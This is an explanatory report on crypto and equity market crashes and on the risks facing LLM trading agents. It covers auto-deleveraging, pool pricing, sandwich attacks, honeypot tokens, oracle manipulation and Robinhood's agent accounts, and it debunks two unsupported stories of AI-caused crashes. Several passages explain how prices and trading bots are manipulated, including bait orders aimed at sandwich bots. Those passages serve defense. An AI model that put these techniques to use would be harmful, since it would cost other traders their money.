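The true total was probably higher. According to Proof of Talk, the Financial Stability Institute called $19 billion a lower bound because exchanges limit how many liquidations they report each second. Binance, the largest crypto exchange, has also stopped offering its files of individual liquidations. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), a study of seven crypto crashes, therefore had to infer forced selling from other trading data. The total value of open perpetuals fell by $94 billion, from $217 billion to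 $123 billion, but that drop also includes positions traders closed voluntarily and the effect of lower prices.

Order books thinned as the selling grew. According to MEXC's *Binance pins crypto’s worst-ever liquidation day on macro risks, not exchange failure*, Binance said market makers' automated risk controls had cut their exposure. Market makers' software had done much the same in the 2010 crash. White reports a dispute over whether the firms abandoned their responsibilities or simply managed their risks, given that nothing obliged them to support the market.

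*Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) measured the effective number of participants supplying standing orders in each token. The average fell from 8.7 at 18:00 UTC to 2.8 at 21:00, and the largest participant's average share rose from 24 to 51 percent. At 21:00, 73 percent of the tokens had fewer than three effective suppliers. An agent that checked only total depth would have missed the risk that a single participant's withdrawal could remove half the orders.

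On Binance, the token ATOM fell from about $4 to $0.001. Deep News' *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* (2025) reprints the exchange's explanation that, with other buyers gone, sell orders reached old bids, some dating back to 2019. A stop-loss order on 1,000 ATOM filled at the low could have brought in $1 instead of about $4,000. Binance's website also showed some prices as zero because the exchange had recently changed the number of decimal places. The data connection that trading software uses was unaffected, but an agent that reads web pages could have taken the zero for a real price.

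### Collateral priced from one order book

Many Binance customers had put up tokens instead of dollars as collateral. These included USDe, which its issuer, Ethena, designed to stay at $1, and WBETH, a token based on ether. Binance valued this collateral using prices from its own order book, according to The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?*. When buyers disappeared from that book, USDe fell to $0.65 and WBETH to about $431, while ether never fell below $3,435, as 1Token's *Binance Assets Depeg Amid Market Volatility* shows. Ethena's founder said USDe fell about 5 percent on the exchange Bybit and less than 1 percent on Kraken, according to COIN360.

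Suppose a trader on Binance has 100,000 USDe and needs $80,000 of collateral to keep a set of positions open. The USDe is worth more than $99,000 at Kraken's price, which would be enough, but only $65,000 at Binance's lowest price. Binance uses its own price, so it starts liquidating even if the trader is right that USDe is still worth nearly a dollar. Because one pool of collateral supports all the positions, the fall in USDe can close trades that don't involve USDe. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* similarly describes how shared collateral ties a whole portfolio to its weakest asset.

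Comparing prices across exchanges would have revealed the gap, but the agent would still have needed spare collateral of another kind. Sending more during the crash might not have worked, since Binance admitted that internal transfers were briefly delayed. It is safer to find out before trading how the exchange values each type of collateral, and then test the account against a collapse in the price the exchange uses. Binance gave a clue to this risk days before the crash, when it announced that it would stop using market prices to value WBETH and a similar token, BNSOL.

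Binance paid about $283 million to customers whose collateral had lost its normal value. The Block reports that the compensation covered liquidations between 21:36 and 22:16 UTC. Binance denied that the collateral problem caused the crash, saying that the market hit its low between 21:20 and 21:21 and that the severe fall in the collateral tokens came after 21:36. According to cryptonewz (2026), Binance later reported that about 75 percent of liquidations came before the mispricing. If those times are right, the mispriced collateral cannot have started the crash, but it could still have caused many of the remaining liquidations. Binance compiled these figures itself, and outsiders cannot fully check them.

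Loke's *What Is October 10th?* reports that the head of OKX, a rival exchange, also blamed Binance's marketing campaigns for turning an ordinary correction into a catastrophe.

### Auto-deleveraging

An exchange can liquidate a losing position only if somebody takes the other side. In an example from Chitra, a trader puts up $1,000 to hold a long position worth $10,000, and the exchange plans to close it once the price falls 9 percent. If the price drops 12 percent before the exchange can sell, the trader loses $1,200, $200 more than the collateral. The exchange still owes that $200 to traders who bet the other way.

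An insurance fund normally covers the shortfall. If the fund runs out, the exchange can use auto-deleveraging (ADL), forcibly reducing or closing profitable positions until it has covered the shortfall. The owners of those positions have broken no rule and may have plenty of collateral.

*Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) describes the usual way of choosing whose positions to close. The exchange multiplies each position's percentage profit by its leverage (the position's size divided by the trader's own money) and closes the positions with the highest scores first. A short position with an 8 percent profit scores 16 at a leverage of two and 80 at a leverage of ten. This tends to close positions with less leverage later, but the formula doesn't distinguish between a bet and a position that protects the trader against losses elsewhere.

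On 10 October, Hyperliquid used auto-deleveraging (ADL) to close $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. Chitra compared these closures with what other formulas would have done using the same public data, and estimates that Hyperliquid took $45.0 million to $51.7 million more from profitable traders than it needed to cover the losses. His comparison also suggests that Binance overused ADL far more than Hyperliquid did. That finding is less certain because, as *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains, Binance does not publish enough information for outsiders to fully audit its decisions.

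Chitra also proves, within his model, that no ADL rule can always keep the exchange solvent, protect its revenue and treat traders fairly. He thinks the fairest rule is to take the same proportion from every profitable trader, as a few smaller exchanges do. Under such a rule, a hedged trader might lose a fifth of the hedge instead of all of it. More than 95 percent of trading in perpetuals still takes place on exchanges that use the usual formula.

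### A hedge with one side removed

Suppose a trader buys 10 bitcoins at $120,000 each and shorts the same amount through perpetuals. Gains and losses on the two positions now offset each other. The trader hopes to collect the regular payments that longs make to shorts when perpetuals trade above bitcoin itself, without betting on the price. The price then falls, and the exchange closes the short through ADL at $110,000. The table ignores fees and the regular payments.

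| Stage | Bitcoin price | Result on the 10 bitcoins | Result on the short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positions opened | $120,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Exchange closes the short | $110,000 | −$100,000 | +$100,000 | $0 |
| Price falls further | $105,000 | −$150,000 | +$100,000 | −$50,000 |
| Price recovers fully | $120,000 | $0 | +$100,000 | +$100,000 |

With the hedge still in place, the total would be zero at every stage. ADL does not cause an immediate loss here, and the trader profits if the price recovers. But the trader is now unintentionally exposed to bitcoin's price during a crash. Selling the coins immediately would end that exposure, but they might fetch much less than $110,000 in a thin order book. Opening a new short could restore the hedge if the exchange is working properly and does not close that one too.

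The position is worse if the trader bought the coins with a loan from another exchange, because the $100,000 profit is not on the exchange that made the loan. If transfers are slow, the lender may liquidate the coins before the money arrives.

BitMEX (2026), another crypto exchange, reported that ADL disrupted hedges of this kind across several venues. Jaupi's *Crypto Derivatives Market Reset After Oct. 10 Crash* relays BitMEX's claim that professional market makers then withdrew orders worldwide, leaving order books at their thinnest since 2022. BitMEX competes with the exchanges it criticizes, and it introduced the usual ADL formula in 2016. Still, its explanation is plausible, because a market maker that cannot count on keeping its hedge has good reason to quote smaller quantities.

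An agent can move down the auto-deleveraging (ADL) queue by using less leverage on its hedge, or it can spread the hedge over several exchanges. It also needs to keep checking that the hedge and the position it protects are still open, and to have a plan in case either is closed.

### Claims that AI agents caused the crash

AMBCrypto's *October 2025's blame game* attributes the crash to AI agents that misread market signals. The article cites no trading records and names no agents to support this, and it gets the day of the week wrong. It also quotes a Binance report as admitting that the exchange liquidated $19.3 billion based on a false price. Binance's October statement contradicts that account. It places the main fall before the collateral problem and does not mention AI agents.

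The claim is therefore unproven. Automated trading clearly played a part, through market makers' risk controls and the exchanges' own liquidation and ADL software, but those systems can work entirely by fixed rules. Hyperliquid's public data can show which account traded and when, but not whether a person, a simple program or a language model made the decision. Identifying LLM agents would require records from whoever ran them or supplied their models.

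## Liquidity pools: price arithmetic, manipulation and recorded losses

Order-book exchanges such as Binance and the LME have staff who can suspend trading or refund customers. A liquidity pool is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, and usually runs with nobody in charge. Any software can trade with it at any hour. A trading agent can use the pool's pricing formula to calculate exactly what an order will cost, provided the pool doesn't change before the order goes through.

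### The constant-product rule

Uniswap V2, one of the most widely copied pool designs, uses the rule x · y = k (Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues, 2026, *Pump-and-Dump meets Honeypot Tokens*), where x and y are the amounts of the two tokens in the pool and a trade must leave their product, k, unchanged. Liquidity providers deposit both tokens and earn fees from traders. The examples ignore fees unless stated otherwise.

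Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and 2,000,000 USDC, a token designed to stay at $1. The product of the two holdings, k, is 2 billion, and the quoted price is 2,000,000 ÷ 1,000, or 2,000 USDC per ETH. An agent pays in 200,000 USDC, raising the pool's USDC to 2,200,000. To keep the product at 2 billion, the pool must hold 2 billion ÷ 2,200,000, or 909.1 ETH. The agent receives the other 90.9 ETH at an average price of 2,200 USDC.

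Now suppose that liquidity providers withdraw 90 percent of both tokens before the agent's order arrives.

| | Full pool | After 90 percent leaves |
|---|---|---|
| ETH in the pool | 1,000 | 100 |
| USDC in the pool | 2,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Quoted price | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| ETH bought with 200,000 USDC | 90.9 | 50 |
| Average price paid | 2,200 | 4,000 |
| Quoted price afterwards | 2,420 | 8,000 |

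The withdrawal doesn't change the quoted price, because the ratio of the two tokens stays the same. But the same order now costs almost twice as much per ETH and leaves the price four times higher.

If a buyer pays in an amount d, the pool pays out x · d ÷ (y + d). The average price is d divided by that payout, or (y + d) ÷ x, which equals the quoted price multiplied by 1 + d/y. The price after the trade is the original price multiplied by (1 + d/y)². Both prices therefore depend on d/y, the order's size relative to the pool. In the full pool, d/y is 0.1, so the buyer pays 10 percent above the quoted price. In the thin pool, d/y is 1, so the buyer pays double the quoted price.

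A quoted price is thus accurate only for a tiny order, so an agent needs to calculate the payout for the amount it wants to trade. A thin pool's price is also cheap to move. Doubling the price takes about 828,000 USDC in the full pool but only 83,000 in the thin one. The buyer can recover most of that money by selling back the ETH. With a 0.3 percent fee, buying enough to double the thin pool's price and selling straight back costs about $350 if nobody else trades in between.

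Arbitrage traders usually close the gap between a pool's price and the wider market. If ETH is priced at 8,000 USDC in the thin pool and $2,000 elsewhere, a trader can buy 50 ETH for $100,000, sell them to the pool for 200,000 USDC and bring its price back to 2,000. Competition for such profits keeps most pools close to the wider market. However, the correction comes after the agent's order, and the trader's $100,000 profit equals the amount the agent overpaid. Newer pool designs let providers concentrate their tokens within a chosen price range, which changes these figures, but large orders still move the price.

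### Prices pushed up before software reads them

Manipulating a price becomes far more profitable when other software relies on it. Suppose a lending contract accepts a rarely traded token as collateral and lends up to half its value. A borrower deposits a million tokens normally worth $0.04 each, or $40,000. If the borrower then buys enough of the token to raise the oracle's reported price to $0.40, the contract values the deposit at $400,000 and lends $200,000. When the buying stops, the price falls back. The borrower keeps the $200,000, and the lenders are left with collateral worth $40,000. The same price could also mislead a trading agent that buys whatever is rising.

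The best-known case is Mango Markets, a crypto exchange that also let users borrow against their positions. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to raise the price of MNGO, the platform's own token. He then used MNGO perpetuals as collateral to withdraw about $110 million of other users' crypto, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. He called this a legal trading strategy. About $67 million was later returned, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* (2025).

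In April 2024, a jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice described the case as the first over open-market manipulation of cryptocurrency. In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian threw out the two commodities convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud.

The wire fraud ruling depended on whether Eisenberg had made a false statement. Prosecutors argued that he implied his collateral was valuable when he pressed the "borrow" button. The judge found that he had not stated anything false, because the platform measured the collateral's value automatically. Mango also had no terms of service, and the judge found no evidence that using the borrow function created a duty to repay. Prosecutors appealed in December 2025. They argue that "borrow" ordinarily implies an intention to repay, and that Mango instructed borrowers in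 its user guide to pay interest and keep enough collateral.

Both sides are partly right about the price, because people had traded MNGO at the level the software recorded, but nobody could have sold Eisenberg's whole position at that level. The software valued a very large holding at the price of small trades, which is the same mistake as multiplying the thin pool's quoted price by the size of an order.

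### Trades placed around a pending order

A trade sent to a blockchain waits to enter the next block of transactions, and Ethereum typically adds a block every 12 seconds. If the waiting order is public, a bot can carry out a sandwich attack by buying the same token first, letting the order go through at the resulting higher price and then selling.

*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) analyzes an attack from 10 May 2025. A bot spent about 1.59 ETH on a token called RATO immediately before a trader spent 0.83 ETH on it. The trader received 157.4 million tokens, 5.8 percent fewer than the 167.1 million they would otherwise have received. The bot then sold its tokens and made about $128 before costs. *Price manipulation schemes of new crypto-tokens in decentralized exchanges* (2025) shows that such attacks are more profitable in pools with low liquidity,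 because an order of a given size moves the price further.

In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) searched three years of trading up to June 2026 for sandwich attacks. On Ethereum they found 1.79 million attacks on publicly visible orders by 195 bots. The bots nearly always made a profit, with a median of around $10. On Solana, a blockchain popular for trading new tokens, the researchers found 28 million attacks that earned 8,631 bots $345 million after fees.

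These totals depend heavily on what counts as an attack. Much ordinary trading also involves buying and selling the same token within a short time, with someone else's purchase in between. Heimbach and colleagues therefore counted only bots that made at least 100 apparent attacks, profited from at least 60 percent of them, and made attacks in at least 25 percent of their trades. One bot accounts for 985,000 of the 1.79 million public attacks on Ethereum, and attacks made up only 29 percent of its trades. Raising the minimum share of trades from 25 to 33 percent would exclude that bot and some others, and cut the total to 760,000.

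Sandwich attacks appear to be uncommon on networks built on top of Ethereum. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) found that most sandwich-like patterns there between January and September 2025 were not genuine attacks, and that most would have produced small losses. Heimbach and colleagues found no persistent attackers on one of these networks, Arbitrum, and only 1,889 attacks on another, Base.

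The main defense is to send orders privately to the firms that assemble blocks. By mid-2026, fewer than a fifth of Ethereum trades were publicly visible in advance, down from 60 percent three years earlier. Private orders still leak, partly because some services show them to selected bots that bid for the right to trade afterwards. Heimbach and colleagues found 30,607 attacks on private Ethereum orders and trace many of them to such services. The network also occasionally discards a block after broadcasting it, which makes the private orders inside it public. In one set of attacks on Base, the bots did not need to see orders because their victims traded so predictably. An agent that buys the same token on a fixed schedule would have the same weakness.

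Attackers' profits can understate victims' losses. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) measured both for 2,932 attacks on private Ethereum orders in November and December 2024. Victims lost $409,237 and attackers gained $293,786, or about $1.39 lost for each dollar gained. The median loss was $26.85 and the largest was $2,744.69. Few traders would notice a loss of $27, but software trades often and can lose that amount many times. One address in the data was attacked 28 times in the two months. As with Hyperliquid's data, the public records do not show which victims were LLM agents.

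### Tokens that traders cannot sell

A pool that works exactly as designed can still hold a token that ordinary buyers cannot sell. Each token has its own contract, which carries out transfers. The common standard for tokens on Ethereum specifies which functions this contract must have but lets the creator decide what they do. A creator can therefore write a token, known as a honeypot, that anyone can buy but only chosen accounts can sell. Ordinary buyers push the price up when they buy but cannot bring it down by selling. An agent that looks only at prices could easily mistake this for strong demand.

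Cernera and colleagues describe one such scheme, run on 11 October 2022. The creator of a token called VAULT put 10 BNB, the currency of the BNB Smart Chain, into a pool with 120,000 VAULT. The creator then approved four other accounts to trade freely and made 30 small trades that made the market look active. A Telegram group then announced that VAULT was about to rise. In the first wave, 33 accounts spent about $1,589 on it and received no tokens. The approved accounts pushed up the price with large purchases and sold all their tokens 15 minutes later, so the chart looked like an ordinary boom and bust. Within about four hours of the announcement, the creator had emptied the pool and moved the money to finance the next token. The researchers linked 27 of these operations, which earned $80,069 in 45 days.

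Across 83 Telegram channels, 2,629 of 3,677 advertised operations used honeypots, and the organizers made more than $7 million. The victims were Telegram subscribers, many of whom must have known they were joining an attempt to inflate a price, so the total does not measure what trading bots lose to honeypots.

According to *Why Trick Me* (2023), the intended victims of honeypots include both ordinary traders and MEV bots, which are programs that profit from the order of transactions in a block. A sandwich bot is easy to bait because it automatically buys whatever token a large pending order is about to buy.

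The largest loss by bots that reached a court involved bait orders instead of honeypot tokens. US prosecutors accused the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno of taking about $25 million from sandwich traders. According to Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), trial evidence showed that the brothers sent orders designed to attract the bots and used a software flaw to see the bots' supposedly private transactions. They then replaced the bait with different transactions, leaving the traders with the loss. The jury could not agree on a verdict. In 2026 a judge relied on the Mango ruling to acquit the brothers because prosecutors had not proved a material false statement. US wire fraud law may therefore not cover every trick that exploits automated traders' software.

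The most direct test for a honeypot is to buy the token on a copy of the blockchain and then try to sell it. HoneyCheck, a tool that Cernera and colleagues built, does this. An immediate sale failed for 1,095 of the 2,121 tokens they examined. Another 191 allowed an immediate sale but blocked a sale attempted up to ten seconds later, and 206 allowed trading but took more than 90 percent of the money as a fee. An agent that tested only an immediate sale would have missed about one honeypot in eight.

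The tool also caught 90 percent of 1,859 known traps that *From Programming Bugs to Multimillion-Dollar Scams* (2023) had identified by manual inspection, and it raised no false alarms on 967 reputable tokens. But a simulated sale shows only that the token can be sold under the conditions tested. *Why Trick Me* describes traps that switch on at a chosen time or once enough people have bought, and a simulation cannot predict whether the creator will later decide to block sales.

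Refusing to buy tokens less than two days old would also have avoided most of these traps, because the creators had made 91 percent of the honeypot tokens less than 48 hours before the operation that used them. Scammers could respond by waiting longer, but that would slow them down.

### Withdrawing the pool

The creator of a token often supplies most of its pool and can usually take that share back. *From Programming Bugs to Multimillion-Dollar Scams* describes scams that end with the creator withdrawing everything, including the valuable tokens that buyers paid in, and disappearing. Withdrawal can ruin holders even when they are free to sell the token.

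Suppose a pool holds 100,000 of a new token and 100,000 USDC, and an agent owns 10,000 tokens. The quoted price is $1, and selling all 10,000 would bring in 9,091 USDC. The creator then withdraws 95 percent of the pool, leaving 5,000 of each token. The quoted price is still $1, but the same sale now brings in only 3,333 USDC. If the creator withdraws everything, the agent has nowhere to sell.

A stop-loss would not trigger, because the price has not fallen. Neither would a loss limit based on the quoted price, at which the holding is still worth $10,000. To detect the loss, the agent would have to keep recalculating what the pool would pay for its whole holding. It can also check beforehand how much of the pool one account owns and whether the contract prevents that account from withdrawing. Honest liquidity providers may also withdraw during a crash, which would reduce what the pool pays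 in the same way.

### Setting a minimum amount

A trader can set a minimum amount to receive from a trade. If the pool would return less, the trade fails and the trader keeps the original tokens, but the network may still charge a fee. If the agent in the first example expects 90.9 ETH from the full pool and accepts up to 1 percent less, it can lose at most 0.9 ETH to a sandwich attack, or about $1,800 at the original price. With a tolerance of 10 percent, the maximum loss is ten times as large.

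A tight minimum sale price, like a limit order, can leave an agent unable to sell in a falling market. If the price drops by 3 percent while a sale with a 1 percent tolerance is waiting, the sale fails. The agent then has to ask for a new quote, and the next attempt may fail too.

The tolerance setting also depends on the quote being reasonable, as a swap in March 2026 showed. A user of the lending platform Aave exchanged about $50.4 million of USDT, another dollar token, for AAVE tokens worth about $36,000. The order went through CoW Swap, a service where competing firms called solvers carry out trades. According to Aave engineer Martin Grabina, whose explanation is reprinted in DeFi Rate's *A $50M Lesson* (2026), the quote already included a price impact of 99 percent. The user accepted it with a tolerance of 1.21 percent and received 0.7 percent more than quoted.

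The constant-product rule explains the result. *US$50M AAVE Trade Gone Wrong Leaves Trader With Just 324 Tokens* (Lourdesamy, 2026) reports that the order ended up in a pool with only about $73,000 of liquidity. If half of that was AAVE, the pool held about $36,500 worth. Under the rule, an order hundreds of times larger than the pool would buy nearly all of its AAVE, and spending more could not buy more than the pool held.

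Aave and CoW Swap disagreed about the cause. Aave mainly blamed an illiquid market, according to The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap*. In CoW Swap's account, as relayed by ForkLog (2026), three solvers gave quotes, the best of which would have returned about $5 million, a loss of around 90 percent. An outdated limit on computing work led the system to reject the better quotes, and the worst one then set the minimum for the order. A solver offering a better price later won two auctions but failed to complete the trade both times. Both explanations can be true, since the market could not absorb $50 million at anything like the normal price, and the software then turned a large loss into a nearly total one.

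The user had confirmed a warning before trading, much as the Citigroup trader had. An agent needs a check it cannot dismiss, one that compares the minimum amount with the order's value at a price from outside the pool. Any sensible threshold would have rejected a trade of $50 million for $36,000.

### Averaging prices and comparing oracles

An oracle can report an average price over a period instead of the latest price, which makes a brief manipulation much less effective. Suppose it averages the price over 30 minutes, or 150 Ethereum blocks. If somebody raises the price of ETH from 2,000 to 8,000 for a single block, the average rises only to 2,040. Keeping the price at 8,000 for ten minutes would raise the average to 4,000, but arbitrage traders would be selling ETH into the pool the whole time, and the manipulator would have to keep buying it. Arbitrage gives only weak protection to a token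 that trades in one small pool, because traders have no other market to buy it from.

The average is just as slow to reflect a real crash. If ETH drops from 2,000 to 1,200 USDC and stays there, the 30-minute average is still 1,733 after ten minutes. A contract that lends up to 80 percent of the average would lend 1,387 USDC against an ETH worth 1,200, and the borrower would profit by never repaying. The contract would also liquidate existing loans too late. A shorter window reduces both the delay and the protection. With a five-minute average, the single-block manipulation would raise the reported price to 2,240.

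An agent can refuse to buy when the latest price is far above the average, and can value its collateral at the lower of the two. Using the lower figure protects against both an inflated latest price and an average that lags when the price falls, but an attacker can still push the latest price down to make the agent sell.

Taking the middle value from several oracles also helps. If three report ETH at 2,000, 2,010 and 8,000, the middle value is 2,010, whereas the simple average is 4,003. An attacker would have to corrupt two of the three to control the middle value. This protection depends on the oracles drawing on different markets, because manipulating one pool would distort every oracle that reads it. None of the 15 published LLM agent designs that Wang and Saxena examined described both tracing a signal to its source and checking it against other sources before acting.

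Oracles can also fail without an attacker. On 10 March 2026, two days before the $50 million swap, a misconfigured oracle at Aave caused about $27 million of liquidations across 34 accounts, according to Dune, a blockchain data company. The oracle priced wstETH, a token that represents ETH deposited to help run the Ethereum network. A borrower could have seen from other sources that the price was wrong, but the contract would still have used its own oracle to decide whether to liquidate, just as Binance used prices from its own order book in October 2025.

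### Pausing a contract

Programmers can write a contract so that designated people can stop it. Mango's operators used this power in response to Eisenberg's trades, as prosecutors pointed out in their appeal, but by then he had taken the money. People are too slow to notice and stop an attack that takes only a few transactions. Software could trigger the pause instead, for example when withdrawals exceed a set amount within an hour, but it might also stop the contract during a genuine rush to sell.

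A pause can hurt the users it is meant to protect. If a lending contract stops accepting deposits while prices keep falling elsewhere, borrowers cannot add collateral and may face liquidation as soon as the contract restarts. An agent that uses a pool to hedge a position elsewhere would lose access to one side of the hedge if the pool were paused.

An emergency pause is also hard to tell apart from a trap, because an owner who can stop all transfers in an emergency can also dishonestly stop everyone from selling. A test sale will succeed in both cases until the owner acts. Before buying, an agent can check who has the power to pause, whether several people must agree to use it, and whether holders could still withdraw their money during a pause.

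## AI agents trading real money: deployments, incidents and code

AI agents are easier to identify at a broker than on a public blockchain, because a broker can require customers to give an agent a separate account. Robinhood has required this since May 2026, and its announcements and help pages describe what the agents may do and how customers can stop them.

### Robinhood's agent accounts

Robinhood (2026) opened its platform on 27 May to customers' AI agents from other companies, such as Anthropic's Claude. The agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets language models use outside services. According to an early Robinhood help page, *Trading with your agent*, an agent can look up prices and holdings, check whether a share is open for trading, simulate an order to see any warnings, and place or cancel a real one. At that stage agents could trade only shares,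 and could not sell borrowed shares to bet on a price fall.

An AI agent at Robinhood can trade only in its own account. If a customer with $50,000 at Robinhood moves $2,000 into that account, the agent can lose the $2,000 but cannot trade the other $48,000. It can still read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's accounts, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. Any data the agent shares with the company that runs the model leaves Robinhood's security systems.

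Robinhood sends a phone notification for every trade by a customer's agent, shows the agent's activity live and lets the customer disconnect it with one tap. Agents sometimes show the customer an order before sending it, but the customer can tell the agent to trade without asking. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* points out that the customer is responsible for the trades either way. Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time" and says it does not supervise or audit these agents.

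That warning is realistic because the notification arrives after the trade, and the disconnect button helps only if the customer sees it and reacts. The Citigroup trader was at work and still took about 14 minutes to stop the sale, while a Robinhood customer might be asleep when the notification arrives.

On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced its own agents, which work inside its app and need no technical setup. The customer picks a model and describes a strategy in ordinary language. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that a demonstration offered OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. He also reported that all of the broker's roughly 29 million customers would get access that week, whereas Robinhood described the agents as "coming soon" to eligible US customers.

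Robinhood's own agents ask the customer to approve each trade unless the customer switches this off. Approval lets customers catch strange orders, but the wait can be expensive when prices are falling. Suppose the agent proposes selling 100 shares at $50 as the price starts to fall, and the customer sees the request 20 minutes later. If the best bid is $44 by then, a market order will bring in at least $600 less than an immediate sale at $50 would have. Customers who want to be able to sell quickly therefore have a reason to switch approval off, and if they do, their agents will trade without their review in a crash.

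Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, which will carry out a standing instruction repeatedly, including overnight. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* for employees testing an early version of the agent suggests how this could work, although the terms for customers may differ. Employees could set automations to run as often as every minute, or in response to market conditions, and place one or more trades each time. They could also open the agent's account as a margin account, where borrowing can make losses larger than the original deposit.

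Under the same terms, pausing an automation stopped new orders but did not cancel orders that Robinhood had already received. A kill switch would also cancel those existing orders. Suppose a share is trading at $50 and the agent has placed a limit order to buy at $45. If the customer sees bad news and pauses the agent, the order stays in the book and can still execute if the price falls to $45, unless the customer cancels it separately.

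Unattended trading could become riskier if regulators approve Robinhood's plan to start weekend share trading in early 2027. Fewer people are likely to trade on a Saturday, so an agent might face a thin order book while its owner is away.

### What the usage figures measure

Some of the more than 150,000 customers who had opened agent accounts at Robinhood by late September 2026 may use the agent only for research, or confirm every order themselves. The figure doesn't show how much money the agents manage, how often they trade or how much they have lost. It also leaves out customers of eToro, Public and Coinbase, which Roberts reports let people connect agents too.

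Robinhood added that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts described this as agents "transacting" that often, but looking up a price also counts as using a tool. The average is about 200 uses a day for each of the 150,000 customers. An agent that checks one price every minute of the six-and-a-half-hour US trading day makes 390 requests without placing an order, so the number of trades could be a tiny fraction of 30 million.

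The choice of model may matter as much to the wider market as the number of accounts, because agents that use the same model are more likely to herd. Robinhood is offering OpenAI's Luna model free until the end of the year, which gives new customers a reason to choose the same one. Shared data also makes herding more likely, and customers can subscribe their agents to the same outside data services, including one that tracks social-media posts about thousands of shares.

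Officials have noticed this risk. Wang and Saxena report that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent SEC Chair Atkins 13 questions in June 2026 about herding and correlated decisions by AI trading agents. They also report that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. According to The Decoder, FINRA, the self-regulator for US brokers, lists AI agents as a new risk area in its 2026 report, and its concerns include agents that go beyond what the user intended. None of these warnings identifies a market fall that LLM agents have caused.

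Banks may also be poorly prepared to stop an AI system that malfunctions. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by Wolters Kluwer, a business information company, in which 72 percent of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures. The figure covers AI models in general, so it does not show how many trading agents lack a kill switch.

### Live contests and individual losses

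Public contests such as Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1, provide some evidence on live trading by having language models trade real money. A live contest avoids one weakness of tests on old prices, which is that the model's training data may include what happened next. But the contest rankings are a poor guide to how the agents would behave in a crash.

One reason is that a short contest will probably not include a crash. If severe crashes happen about once a year, a three-week contest has roughly a 6 percent chance of including one. Entering more models doesn't help much, because they all trade during the same three weeks.

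Borrowing also gives luck a large role, so the winning model may simply have taken a large risk that paid off. Suppose two models each start with $10,000 and use ten times leverage, one betting that bitcoin will rise and the other that it will fall. If bitcoin rises 5 percent, the first has $15,000 and the second has $5,000. If the contest ended a week earlier or later, the second might be ahead.

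The accounts are also too small to provide much evidence about slippage. A single agent can usually sell a few thousand dollars of bitcoin at close to the quoted price, but thousands of agents selling together would get a worse one. The record of each decision is more useful than the ranking, because it can show whether a model kept to its own loss limit when the price moved sharply or added to a losing position.

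An owner's account of a loss can prove that a particular failure is possible if it includes order records, but it can't show how common the failure is, since people are more likely to write about a spectacular loss than an uneventful month. A list of trades is also not enough to identify the cause. If an agent sells everything at the bottom, the owner may have given it a bad instruction, the model may have misread the news, or the broker's software may have supplied a wrong price.

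Robinhood promises that its support staff can compare what a customer asked an agent to do with what the agent did. In its test with employees, it logged every prompt, response and action. If it keeps similar records for customers and releases them to regulators after a crash, investigators could reconstruct many of the decisions made by Robinhood's own agents.

### Two crash stories without records

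Two widely copied stories describe crashes that AI agents supposedly caused in early 2026. One comes from *AI Agents Cause First Major Financial Trading Incident*, a post by CallSphere, a company that sells AI voice agents. According to the post, the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 2.3 percent in 47 seconds at 10:23 a.m. on 11 March, after dozens of agents reacted to an analyst's downgrade of three chip companies. The post gives the total loss as about $500 million.

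These numbers don't fit together. The companies in the S&P 500 are worth tens of trillions of dollars, so a 2.3 percent fall would have erased at least hundreds of billions. The three chip shares supposedly fell 18 to 24 percent and almost fully recovered within four minutes. US exchanges pause trading for five minutes when a large company's shares stay at the edge of their permitted price range, which is normally 5 percent either side of their recent average. Smaller companies can have wider ranges, but a fall that steep should still have hit the limit, and the post does not mention a pause in any of the three shares.

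CallSphere's account of the official response is also unconvincing. It names Caroline Crenshaw as the SEC chair who announced new rules on 15 March, but lawmakers addressed their questions to Chair Atkins three months later. It dates the announcement to a Sunday and the SEC report that supposedly preceded it to a Saturday. The post also blames the 2010 crash on a single spoofing algorithm, which is not what the official inquiry found. It lists headlines attributed to Reuters, Bloomberg and three other publications, but no SEC document or exchange data.

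Even if something like this did happen, the speed would suggest that the sellers were not like the LLM agents researchers have timed. The agents in the story began selling within 800 milliseconds of the downgrade, which would be slow for a high-frequency trader but is about 300 times faster than TradingAgents.

The other story, BlockEden.xyz's *The February Wick*, claims that 15,000 AI agents running the same open-source trading model destroyed $400 million of value in three seconds on Solana. The article doesn't name the day, the liquidity pool or the trading model, but it gives four block numbers, 1,234,567 to 1,234,570, spaced one second apart.

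Those block numbers look like placeholders. The article gives Solana's block time as 400 milliseconds, so three seconds should cover seven or eight blocks instead of three. At that speed, a blockchain would reach block 1,234,567 less than six days after launch, but Solana had been running for years by February 2026. The count of 15,000 agents is also doubtful, because 10,000 of them seem to be sell orders from automatic liquidations. The article also lists a source whose title begins "Feb 11, 2026: AI Didn't Crash Markets".

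Anyone can look up transactions on Solana, so a real crash there would be easy to document. The pool's address and a few transaction records would be enough to start checking, but BlockEden.xyz provides neither.

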